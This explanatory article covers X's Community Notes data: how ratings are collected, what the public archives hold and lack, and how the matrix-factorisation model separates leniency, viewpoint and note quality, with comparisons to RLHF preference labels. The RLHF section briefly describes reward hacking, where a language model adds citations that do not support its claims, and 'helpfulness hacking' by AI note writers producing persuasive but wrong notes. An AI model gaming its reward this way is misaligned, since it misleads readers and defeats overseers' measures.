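# What Large Open Datasets of Crowd Fact-Check Ratings Reveal About Rater Disagreement

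## What are crowd fact-check ratings, and why compare them with AI preference labels?

Crowd fact-check ratings are ordinary social media users' judgements of short corrections written by other users. The first large programme to collect them was Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter). A contributor who finds a post misleading proposes a note that corrects it or adds context, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and an algorithm uses those ratings to determine whether the note is shown to everyone on X. X makes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm's code public, so outsiders can see how individual contributors rated each note and where they disagreed.

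Companies that build AI systems collect similar judgements. They show people two outputs of a language model, ask which is better, and use the answers in training. When the answers conflict, some people may have made a mistake, or people may want different things. Disagreement over fact-check notes raises a similar question, which researchers can study using several years of public ratings. Whether findings about notes apply to AI training depends on how alike the two kinds of judgement are.

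### The life of a note

Columbia Journalism Review reported on a post that baselessly claimed Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed a note refuting the claim the same day, and the note reached Helpful status about three hours later. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. After about a day, the note lost its Helpful status and went back to needing more ratings.

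The person who proposed that note had to qualify first. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for contributors as an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules. X admits applicants every week through a randomised process, according to testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee reproduced on openparliament.ca. Under a rule that Twitter introduced in 2022, new contributors can rate notes but can't propose them until their score, called Rating Impact, rises from zero to five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's final status and falls when it does not.

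Since September 2025, software has also been allowed to propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written from inside X, describes the rules. An AI writer must pass automatic quality checks on its 50 most recent trial notes before contributors see any of its work, and only people rate notes. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those published. Three months earlier, all AI writers together had produced only 12.7% of proposed notes, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of the public data by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Most research on the ratings uses older data, in which people wrote nearly all the notes.

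At first, only contributors can see a proposed note. They may find it under the post or in a tab that lists ten posts whose notes lack ratings. The tab is meant to draw ratings from people with diverse perspectives, according to *Needs Your Help ranking*, a page of Community Notes' documentation. Contributors also receive notifications. A rater picks one of the three verdicts and can tick reasons for it, such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language".

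The algorithm then looks for bridging, which means approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. It infers who usually disagrees from past ratings, and a large majority from one camp is not enough. Each note carries one of three statuses:

- *Currently Rated Helpful*: the note is published, and all users see it under the post.
- *Currently Rated Not Helpful*: raters have turned it down.
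- *Needs More Ratings*: the algorithm has reached no verdict.

Most notes never leave the Needs More Ratings status. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be published, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer. The R Street Institute describes others that have dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, but that the algorithm holds back because the favourable ones come predominantly from one side of the political spectrum. A note may therefore be undecided because few people rated it or because raters disagreed, and readers can't tell which from the status alone.

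*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes from between November 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 10.0% were published, and 30.2% of the published notes later disappeared, as the Kennedy note did, because the algorithm keeps recalculating as ratings arrive. The R Street Institute found a median wait of 6.3 hours among human-written notes that received a verdict. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted from the misleading post instead of from the note, and found a median of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appeared. The author of a post can ask for an additional review of a note but cannot take it down. X says that its own teams cannot edit notes and that notes do not represent the company's view.

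### From Birdwatch to other platforms

Twitter launched the programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for a small group of users in the United States. In the pilot, Twitter chose the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of who had given them. Contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side, as Mohammadi and colleagues recount, so Twitter moved to bridging. It renamed the programme Community Notes in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, and expanded it to other countries over the next two years. Meta announced its version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the feature has fully launched only in the United States, where Meta has ended its third-party fact-checking programme, and is being tested in 16 Latin American countries. Meta offers raters two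 verdicts instead of three and ignores a contributor's ratings until they have made ten. Li, De and colleagues (2025) mention in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes and that YouTube has tested one on videos.

### "Helpful" does not mean "true"

Traditional fact-checkers try to establish what the evidence shows, while Community Notes looks for consensus among people with different perspectives. Mohammadi and colleagues take this contrast from earlier work on the programme. That consensus often matches the evidence. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate. But that figure covers only one subject and doesn't measure how many accurate notes raters rejected.

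During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating its vote counts, and offered the changing numbers as evidence of rigging. The AP, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the allegation, and fact-checkers quickly wrote it up. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that people and AI writers both proposed notes, but none passed the rating process. ISD likewise found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished.

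The Kennedy note's status, for example, had changed by the second day, although the claim was as baseless as it had been on the first.

Part of the gap comes from what raters judge. They consider a note's accuracy, but also the quality of its source, the neutrality of its language, and whether it is clear and answers the post's claim. A rater may also agree with everything in a note and still think the post needed no correction, which the R Street Institute found was the most common complaint about AI-written notes. A Not Helpful rating is therefore weak evidence that the rater thinks the note is false, and counting these ratings as factual mistakes would overstate how often raters get facts wrong.

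### How AI developers train on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text, so it can continue a sentence in both good and bad ways. Preference-based training makes the continuations people like more likely. Annotators compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a numerical score, how much people would approve of an output. They then repeatedly generate outputs, score them, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

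The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives output A the score *a* and output B the score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose it. In training, the reward model infers scores from choices, so if 73 of 100 annotators chose A, it learns a lead of about one point. It learns the same lead whether the other 27 misread the question or understood it but had different tastes.

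Those two cases differ in label noise, which is error in a label relative to the quantity it is meant to measure. Someone who means to press Helpful and hits Not Helpful has added noise. Someone who rejects every note on a satirical post because they think jokes never need correcting has expressed a stable view. We can't say how noisy such ratings are until we decide what they are meant to measure. This person's rejections of accurate notes are errors if the ratings are meant to measure accuracy, but all of their ratings are correct if the goal is to measure what they find helpful.

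A rater model predicts how a particular rater, or a particular kind of rater, will judge an item. If someone had rejected ten notes on satire, it would predict an eleventh rejection whatever the rest of the crowd thought. An ordinary reward model makes the same prediction for everybody. Li and colleagues propose combining the two ideas for notes by predicting the ratings of many different types of user, using them to work out how well a note would bridge, and using that result as the reward.

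The last term, reward hacking, means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose annotators tend to prefer answers with references. The reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the language model then learns to add references that do not support its claims, which raises its score without improving its answers. Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem in Community Notes, "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer becomes skilled at writing notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong.

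### How far the comparison holds

A rater who marks a note Helpful and an annotator who picks answer A are both reporting approval, which may reflect accuracy, tone, length or a welcome conclusion. Raters and annotators each judge only a small share of the items. If every rater in the data of Chuai and colleagues had rated every note, there would be about 7,300 times as many ratings, so the programme has to estimate each rater's outlook from relatively few. Neither group is a random sample of the public, since raters sign themselves up and AI companies recruit their annotators, often a small group. Both kinds of judgement are also reduced to one number per item. An AI output gets a reward, and a note gets a note intercept, which is the approval left over after the algorithm accounts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint.

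The reward and the note intercept diverge when a crowd splits into camps. Suppose nearly all of the 73 people who preferred A belong to one political camp and the other 27 to its rival. The standard reward model still gives A its lead of one point, but bridging would discount this approval because the camps explain it. A note can therefore have a low intercept even when a large majority favours it, so a low intercept does not imply a low reward.

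Unlike most chatbot answers, a note makes a factual claim and cites a source, so researchers can check its accuracy and compare that with how raters judged it. They can check some chatbot answers the same way, but not a wedding speech. Annotators who dissent about a speech are more likely to have different taste, and less likely to be mistaken, than raters who dissent about a note. An estimate of the share of error in note ratings is therefore a poor guide to the share of error in preference labels generally.

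Volunteers on X choose which notes to rate, and may rate one because it angered them, while annotators on a commissioned job usually rate whatever their employer supplies. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings surged once a note was published and that the balance of verdicts shifted, so the people rating a note on its second day can differ from those whose ratings got it published. Because volunteers choose what they rate, their ratings may show a sharper split than the same people would produce on items assigned at random. The finding that raters fall into lasting camps is therefore safer to apply to AI training than estimates of how large those camps are.

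Finally, raters judge each note alone, while annotators usually compare two outputs. A lenient rater can mark every note Helpful, so the algorithm must correct for leniency. In a comparison, leniency raises a person's opinion of both outputs equally and doesn't affect which one they prefer. However, a comparison can't show that both outputs were bad, as separate ratings can.

In one case, crowd fact-check ratings already serve as AI preference labels. The Community Writer relies in part on a version of Grok, the company's language model, further trained to write notes. Miller and colleagues explain that this training draws on what people have found helpful, so that the model will write notes that people find helpful in future.

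## What do the public archives contain, and what is missing from them?

X publishes the Community Notes data as plain-text tables that anyone can download. The four most useful for studying disagreement cover the notes, the ratings, each note's status history, and contributors' enrolment. A researcher can use these tables to follow one contributor through thousands of ratings, but won't learn the person's name, politics or profession from them.

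### The four tables

The notes table has one row per note. Mohammadi and colleagues list its contents as the note's full text, the time of writing, IDs for the note, its author and the post, and the author's answers on whether the post is misleading and whether the note cites trustworthy sources. The answer about the post affects how to read the ratings, because some contributors write notes to argue that a post needs no correction, often beginning with "NNN" for "note not needed". Someone who rates such a note Helpful is voting against a correction, so a researcher who ignores this field would put some raters on the wrong side of a dispute.

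The ratings table has one row per rating and is so large that X splits it up. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses eight rating files released on 14 June 2026. The status history lists the statuses each note has received and when. The enrolment table records contributors' standing in the programme, including whether an account is an AI writer. The online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* uses that entry to separate AI-written notes from human ones. It also identifies collaborative notes, which an AI starts at a contributor's request and people then refine.

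Each note's ID links it to its ratings and statuses. X identifies each contributor by a code instead of an account name, and uses the same code for the notes they write and the ratings they give. Andreou and Sirivianos used these codes to match almost two million notes to writers who had also rated other people's notes.

Birdwatch's *Download Data*, a guide to an early version of the release, says that Twitter aimed to publish a new cumulative copy daily, leaving out anything from the previous 48 hours. Deleted notes and ratings dropped out of later copies, but the status history kept a deleted note's ID, author code and past statuses. In 2026, according to the tracker, about 5% of the notes that the status history marks as helpful are absent from the notes files, perhaps because their authors or X removed them. Researchers can't read the text of those notes.

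### One row of the ratings table

Suppose a contributor sees a note correcting a joke. They think its sources are good but that nobody needed the correction, and they settle on Somewhat Helpful. This invented row shows how the main fields would look:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| noteId | 1900000000000000001 | The note |
| raterParticipantId | 7C1E40…B9 | The rater's code |
| createdAtMillis | 1767268800000 | Noon UTC on 1 January 2026, in milliseconds since 1970 |
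| helpfulnessLevel | SOMEWHAT_HELPFUL | The verdict |
| helpfulGoodSources | 1 | Reason ticked |
| notHelpfulIncorrect | 0 | Reason not ticked |
| notHelpfulNoteNotNeeded | 1 | Reason ticked |
| helpful | 0 | Retired column, no longer in use |

The layout follows a real rating from January 2024 in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), part of an independent copy of the data. The rating's row has 22 columns for reasons, nine favourable and 13 unfavourable, and Twitter had already retired six of them. The reasons are valuable because they distinguish objections that the verdict groups together. For example, they separate raters who dispute a note's facts ("incorrect") from those who may accept everything it says but think it unnecessary ("note not needed").

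The data still includes retired columns that can mislead analysts. Until 30 June 2021, raters gave a yes-or-no answer, stored in columns named "helpful" and "notHelpful". Twitter then introduced the three verdicts and stored them in a new column, but kept the old columns. In the 2024 row, the verdict is Helpful but the old "helpful" column contains a zero, so anyone who analysed only that column would miss the approval.

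Twitter also added "note not needed" to the list of reasons after the programme began, so an early rating without that reason doesn't show that the rater thought the note was needed. Early raters also answered a separate question, later dropped, about whether they agreed with the note. Their ratings offer a rare chance to compare agreement with helpfulness directly, but they come from a small American pilot and may not represent the later crowd.

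If a rater changes their mind about a note, the public files probably contain only the latest verdict. Each rating has a single creation time, and Birdwatch Archive identifies it by combining the note's ID with the rater's code, so the identifier can't distinguish two ratings of the same note by the same person. Having both ratings would help researchers study label noise, because different answers from one person about the same note are good evidence of inconsistency. Someone who had saved the daily files could compare them to look for such reversals.

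### Growth, then a sudden loss

Mohammadi and colleagues counted 1,614,743 notes written by 227,702 contributors by January 2025, four years after the launch. Later studies also cover the ratings. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) uses data up to March 2025, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) uses data up to December 2025. Andreou and Sirivianos used two releases from the summer of 2026. They filtered both by repeatedly removing notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten until no such notes or raters remained.

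| Date of data | Notes | Raters | Ratings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.9 million | – | 135 million | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 2 December 2025 | over 2.2 million | about 1.3 million | about 184 million | Nudo and colleagues |
| 14 June 2026, filtered | 2.33 million | 1.07 million | 212.9 million | Andreou and Sirivianos |
| 5 July 2026, filtered | 718,000 | 531,000 | 55.7 million | Andreou and Sirivianos |

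The apparent fall in raters between December and June may come entirely from the filter, which drops people who rated only a few notes. Counts of notes also vary between studies. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reports that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found 1.76 million notes in the public data up to March 2025, about 140,000 fewer than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found. Deleted notes could explain some of the gap, because they stay in the status history after leaving the notes table.

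The fall between June and July 2026 is far too large for such explanations. In three weeks the release lost 74% of its usable ratings, 69% of its notes and half of its raters. This pattern suggests whole notes went missing along with their ratings. Half of the notes in the June data had at least 37 ratings. If X had removed ratings at random, a note with 37 would have kept about ten and usually passed the filter, so roughly half or more of the notes should have survived, but only 31% did.

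Andreou and Sirivianos report the loss without giving a cause, and X does not appear to have announced one. X offers only its newest release, so they could not download the June ratings again. They had already used those ratings to test whether raters disagree along one line or two, but they had to use the smaller July release to test for a third. Other researchers can't fully rerun the June analysis from X's current files, and they can't assume that the notes left in July are typical of those that disappeared.

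Copies made outside X offer some protection against data loss. Ben Pettis, a media researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set up Birdwatch Archive during Twitter's turmoil under Elon Musk because he feared the platform would fail. His script saved the daily files to public storage. Mohammadi and colleagues separately preserved the ratings from the first four years, but in less detail than X's files.

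### What the tables leave out

The ratings table has no field for a rater's party. Nudo and colleagues found that the release also doesn't identify who wrote the posts that notes are attached to. To study politics, they used notes that Renault and colleagues had matched to posts by Republican and Democratic accounts, which gave them 18.2 million ratings, about a tenth of the total, by 733,750 raters. The party labels in that set describe the people who wrote the posts, not the raters. A researcher can guess that someone who keeps approving corrections of Republicans leans Democratic, but because that guess comes from the ratings, it isn't independent evidence that politics explains them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this circularity by using separate data on ideology from 13 countries.

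The archives also don't record raters' expertise. A virologist's rating of a note about vaccines would have the same kind of row as a rating from someone who has never read a vaccine study. Past ratings might indicate a rater's interest in medicine, but they wouldn't show how much the rater knows about it.

The files also don't record which notes a contributor saw but did not rate. In the June 2026 data, more than 99.99% of possible rater-note pairs have no rating. In most of these cases the person probably never saw the note, but in some they read it and didn't rate it. The archive doesn't distinguish between the two, so researchers can't use it to measure how much volunteers choosing which notes to rate widens the recorded split.

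No column records an independent verdict on a note's accuracy, and the note's status can't substitute for one because X computes it from the ratings. Researchers have to check the note themselves, and they need the original post to do so. The notes table contains only the post's ID, and Pettis warns in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* that the original posts can no longer be displayed reliably. Once a post is gone, even an expert may be unable to judge whether the note answered it.

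The release also contains little information about which accounts are automated. X labels the AI writers that it officially admits, but other automated accounts are unlabeled. The most prolific author in the data of Mohammadi and colleagues wrote 33,186 notes, which warned about cryptocurrency scams and linked only to one antivirus website. The account looks automated, but there is no way to confirm this from the public data.

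Finally, X does not release notes' viewpoint factors, which are the positions its algorithm infers for them on an axis of disagreement. Researchers can estimate these factors from the ratings because X publishes its code. Andreou and Sirivianos checked their own version of the calculation against X's decisions, using an earlier and smaller set of notes. Published notes had a higher note intercept than rejected ones in 99.3% of comparisons. The figure fell to 88% when they compared published notes with all others, including the many that were still undecided. Their estimates track X's decisions closely but are not X's own numbers. The calculation also requires a full set of ratings, so the loss of the June file makes the factors harder to estimate.

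Contributors could supply some of the missing personal information. X lets users download an archive of their own activity, and Princeton University has asked contributors to donate theirs. Each archive includes the person's ratings and reasons, the accounts they follow, the posts they have liked and the interests X has assigned to them. Researchers could use these archives to link ratings to political behaviour elsewhere on the platform, but people willing to share so much information may differ from other contributors.

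### Other datasets

The curated dataset of Mohammadi and colleagues is the easiest way to study the early years. It covers January 2021 to January 2025 and divides the ratings into 49 monthly files. It adds each note's language and links, and a topic for English notes. It also maps who rated whom. If Ana rated three of Ben's notes Helpful and one Not Helpful in a month, the map has an arrow from Ana to Ben with those two counts. Researchers can use the maps to study whether the same people repeatedly reject each other's notes. The maps are less useful for finding out why, because the monthly files include the verdicts but not the reasons.

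Smaller studies can collect data that X's files lack. Andreou and Sirivianos cite two that asked crowds about the news itself rather than notes. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen et al., 2021) compared a politically balanced crowd with professional fact-checkers. *Investigating differences in crowdsourced news credibility assessment* (Bhuiyan et al., 2020) compared crowd ratings with those of experts in journalism and science.

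| Dataset | Items judged | Raters | What is known about raters | Outside check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's release, 5 July 2026, filtered | 718,000 notes | 531,000 | Past ratings and reasons | None |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Notes from 2021 to January 2025 | All who rated in that period | Past ratings, and whose notes they rated | None |
| Nudo and colleagues, political subset | 218,382 notes | 733,750 | Past ratings, and the party of the accounts whose posts drew the notes | None |
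| Allen and colleagues | Contested political news | Small, balanced crowd | Political side | Professional fact-checkers |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues | News | Crowd and experts | Whether they are experts, and in which field | Journalism and science experts |

X's files are better for finding patterns across many topics and following one person over time, while the smaller studies are better for checking whether a dissenting rater was wrong, because they include an outside judgement for comparison.

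Comparable evidence from other platforms is scarce. Meta describes who can contribute to its programme and where it operates, and TikTok has reported tens of thousands of contributors to Footnotes in its first year. This information doesn't show how individual people rated the same note. Most of what researchers know about disagreement over crowd-written notes therefore comes from X users. Nudo and colleagues attribute the research focus on X to its transparency and accessible data.

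## How can one set of ratings be separated into leniency, viewpoint and shared judgement?

A contributor may mark a note Helpful because they approve of nearly everything, because the note suits their politics, or because it is clear and well sourced. One rating can't show which reason applied. The contributor's other ratings help, since someone who approved 95 of their last 100 notes reveals little by approving one more. X's algorithm applies this reasoning to every rater and note at once. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues published its model in *Birdwatch* (2022), while Twitter was still running the programme as a pilot.

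### The model

The model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

Researchers usually write this as r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n, where u is the rater and n is the note. Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0.

The global mean is a baseline for how readily the crowd approves of notes. The rater intercept measures leniency, so a person with an intercept of 0.2 should rate every note 0.2 higher than an average rater with the same viewpoint. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint factor, which is a position on a line of disagreement. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating if they lie on the same side of zero and lowers it if they lie on opposite sides. The model estimates these factors from the ratings, without labels for left or right, so raters who judge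 the same notes alike end up with similar factors.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) uses the term "de-ideologised rating" for what remains of a rating after subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the product of the factors. The note intercept is roughly the average of these remainders across everyone who rated the note, so it is high when people approve of the note more than their leniency and viewpoint would predict. Subtracting the note intercept from a de-ideologised rating leaves the residual.

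The formula is a rater model like those recommender systems use to predict what each customer will like. When Community Notes scores a note, it ignores the personal part of the prediction and uses only the number that is the same for every rater.

### Two notes and 100 raters

Suppose 80 raters on the left have a factor of −1 and 20 on the right have a factor of +1. All are equally lenient, and the global mean is zero to keep the sums simple. Everyone on the left approves note A, and everyone on the right rejects it. On each side, 70% of raters approve note B.

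| | Left approving | Right approving | Raw mean | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

For note A, the prediction must be 1 for the left and 0 for the right. This means intercept − factor = 1 and intercept + factor = 0, so the intercept is 0.5 and the factor is −0.5. For note B, both sides average 0.70, so the factor is zero and the intercept is 0.70. A simple vote would rank A first, but the model ranks B first. The sizes of the two camps don't affect the result, so A's intercept would still be 0.50 with 990 raters on the left and ten on the right.

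Note A also leaves no residuals, because viewpoint accounts for every one of its ratings. Note B has the better score but leaves large residuals, because the model predicts 0.70 for everybody, while 70 people gave the note 1 and the other 30 gave it 0. The model can't explain this disagreement. Those 30 people may have misjudged the note, or they may object to something unrelated to left and right.

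### Fitting the model

In practice nobody knows the raters' positions in advance, and the algorithm has to work out raters and notes together. It looks for the set of numbers that makes this total as small as possible:

sum of (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two penalise large values, which is called regularisation. The fit starts with rough guesses and repeatedly adjusts every number slightly to lower the total. In the refit by Andreou and Sirivianos, 300 rounds of adjustment took about three hours on one graphics processor. Missing ratings do not affect the fit because, as the textbook chapter *Matrix Factorization* explains, this kind of loss does not treat them as zeros.

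The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one. The effect is clearest for a note that only one side has rated. Suppose all 80 raters on the left approve note C and nobody on the right has seen it. An intercept of 1 with a factor of 0 would fit these ratings perfectly, as would an intercept of 0 with a factor of −1 and many combinations in between. The combination with the smallest total penalty is an intercept of about 0.17 and a factor of about −0.83. With equal penalties, the intercept would be 0.50. The unequal penalties mean that the model attributes approval mainly to viewpoint when viewpoint can explain it, and only the rest to the note's intercept.

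### Notes and raters with few ratings

The penalties also pull poorly known notes towards zero. With the viewpoint factor held fixed, Goyal and colleagues show that

note intercept = sum of de-ideologised ratings / (number of ratings + penalty).

If those ratings average 0.45 and the penalty is 0.15, a note with one rating gets an intercept of 0.39, a note with five gets 0.44, and a note with 50 gets almost 0.45. The note with one rating falls below the 0.40 needed for publication, although its average is the same as the others'.

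The strength of the penalties depends on whether the code sums or averages the errors and penalties. The figures above assume that it sums the errors over all ratings and the penalties over all raters and notes. Andreou and Sirivianos fit the model with summed errors and describe X's code as doing the same. If a program averaged both quantities instead, the effective penalty on note intercepts would be multiplied by the mean number of ratings per note, which was about 91 in the June 2026 data. A note with five ratings would then keep 27% of its average instead of 97%.

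The choice between sums and averages matters most for notes that have just begun to attract approval from the other side. If one person on the right now approves note C, its intercept jumps from 0.17 to 0.96 with sums but reaches only 0.32 with averages. The numbers here therefore illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate what X's system would do to a real note.

The algorithm also pulls its estimates for raters with short histories towards zero, which makes these raters look politically neutral. Goyal and colleagues regard this as both a strength and a vulnerability. Without it, a handful of ratings could place a newcomer at an extreme. But the algorithm doesn't discount a neutral rater's approval as partisan, so a committed partisan with few ratings can have more influence on a note's score than the same person would have later.

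### What the factors leave open

The sign of a factor has no meaning by itself. Multiplying every rater's and every note's factor by −1 changes none of the products, predictions or penalties. One fit may therefore put the left at −1 and the next at +1, so researchers have to look at which notes lie at each end before they can name the ends. Signs can also flip between parts of the same dataset if few raters connect them, so X first fits one group of raters and starts the full fit from the result.

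Models with two factors have a further ambiguity. They place each rater and note at a point on a map, and rotating the map changes the coordinates but not the predictions. For example, a rater at (1, 0) and a note at (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. After a quarter turn they are at (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the dot product is still 0.6. A researcher who wants to interpret an axis must therefore choose a rotation by some rule. Andreou and Sirivianos rotate the map so that the first axis captures as much of the variation among notes as possible.

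The position of zero is less obvious and can change which note wins. In the example, zero lay midway between the camps. If we moved it to the average position of the 100 raters, the left would be at −0.4 and the right at +1.6. Note A could keep its factor of −0.5 and have an intercept of 0.80, and the model would still predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right. Note B's intercept would stay at 0.70, so A would win again.

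Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalties. The penalty on rater factors pulls zero towards the bulk of the crowd. The penalty on note intercepts resists that move if the archive contains notes favoured by each side, since the move would raise some intercepts and lower others. Note A, for example, has a mirror image that only the right approves. The squared intercepts of these two notes add up to 0.50 with zero midway between the two sides, and to 0.68 with zero at the crowd's average. The model therefore usually discounts one-sided approval, but a very lopsided crowd can weaken the discount.

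### From a score to a status

The core rule publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. Notes below −0.05 become Currently Rated Not Helpful, and those in between need more ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this lower threshold, which was originally −0.08. Notes with strong viewpoint factors need an even lower intercept to be rejected, so a note that one camp loves and the other hates tends to remain undecided.

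These thresholds apply only to the note's intercept, which excludes the global mean. If the global mean in the example were 0.2 instead of zero, note A would have an intercept of 0.30 and note B 0.50, so only B would qualify.

Twitter's first version already ran the model twice. The first run gave each note a provisional status. The algorithm then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, as well as some people who had written poorly received notes, and ran the model again on the remaining raters. In the pilot, this filter removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The final scores left out many of the people who disagreed with the provisional result, so studying only the remaining ratings will show less disagreement than the crowd expressed.

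X has since added other models and rules to this basic algorithm. According to Community Notes documentation (2025), a Core model scores notes rated mostly in countries where the programme is well established, an Expansion model covers newer countries, and Topic models use only the ratings on one subject. The Topic models skip the filter on raters because it would leave them too little data. Andreou and Sirivianos also list models for particular groups of raters, a Gaussian aggregation method, a minimum number of net helpful ratings, and a rule that the note's viewpoint factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A's factor is outside that range, so it would fail this rule regardless of its intercept.

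Other additions use the reasons raters tick. If "Incorrect" is common among raters who the model predicts would not choose it, the note must meet a higher threshold for publication and may become ineligible. A separate factorisation measures agreement that a note is harassing or abusive. Since February 2025, X has also rejected some notes without relying on the intercept. Such a rejection requires at least three raters on each side of zero on the viewpoint scale, an average rating of 0.4 or less from each side, and a mean of those two averages of 0.3 or less.

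X also delays publishing every qualifying note by at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. It can extend the delay to as much as 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will later lose its Helpful status. The final decision still comes from the factor model.

### Twitter's first tests

Wojcik and colleagues had little data from the pilot. In its first 45 weeks, half of the notes got four ratings or fewer. After dropping notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, they had 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people. A second viewpoint factor barely improved predictions on such a small dataset, so they used only one.

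Notes chosen by matrix factorisation were tested on Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. In the December 2021 survey, with 7,387 respondents and 38 notes, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. Birdwatch's earlier rule picked notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Those notes reduced agreement by 22%, the same as the average for all the notes in the test. Readers also found the new method's notes more helpful than those of the baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

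The gain among Republicans is what we would expect if the old vote had favoured notes that appealed to a mostly left-leaning crowd. But Twitter used the same survey to choose among eight ranking algorithms, and the top performer in such a comparison usually owes some of its lead to luck. A larger survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, found a 26% reduction in agreement. It also included notes that scored too low for publication, which could account for some of the fall. This survey did not compare the model with any other method, so the only direct evidence that the model works better than a vote comes from the December notes.

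### How closely outsiders can reproduce the scores

The note intercepts that Andreou and Sirivianos estimated closely match X's decisions. The area under the curve (AUC) is how often a published note scores higher than an unpublished one when the two are compared. It was 0.993 against rejected notes and 0.880 against all unpublished notes, where guessing would give 0.5. The second figure is lower because unpublished notes also include undecided ones, some with good scores, that other rules or a lack of ratings held back.

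The viewpoint factor alone scored 0.44, close to guessing, so a note's side of the political divide does little to predict whether X will publish it. The note's intercept is a strong predictor.

Predicting ratings that were not used to fit the model is a better test of the viewpoint term. In the July 2026 data, a model with only intercepts had a typical error of 0.377 on the rating scale from 0 to 1. Adding one viewpoint factor cut the error by 18%, to 0.309. A person's past agreements and disagreements therefore help predict their next rating, even after accounting for their leniency and the note's popularity.

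### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that leniency adds the same amount to every rating, but this can't hold near the ends of the scale. The model predicts that a person with a leniency of 0.3 will give 0.8 where others give 0.5. Where others give 0.9, it predicts 1.2, which is above the top of the scale.

Equally lenient raters can also differ in how much attention they pay. Someone who marks every note Helpful has a high rater intercept, and once the model subtracts it, their remainders are about the same for good and bad notes. The model still gives these remainders as much weight as anyone else's, so they lower the scores of good notes and raise those of bad ones. Goyal and colleagues examined 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election and found that raters differ in how strongly they respond to a note's estimated quality.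 This responsiveness was stable when they split the ratings in half, which supports weighting raters by reliability.

The model also gives each rater one position for all subjects and all years. If someone's views change, that position is a compromise between their old ratings and their new ones. Alimohammadi and colleagues refitted the model week by week around the autumn of 2022, when Twitter began to reward contributors for matching a note's final status. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the product of the factors fell from 0.79 to 0.53, so the model's measure of viewpoint became a much poorer guide to how they rated. Raters in the smaller camp also moved closer to zero, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41. The incentives may have caused these shifts, but the news and the crowd were changing in the same months,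 and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects.

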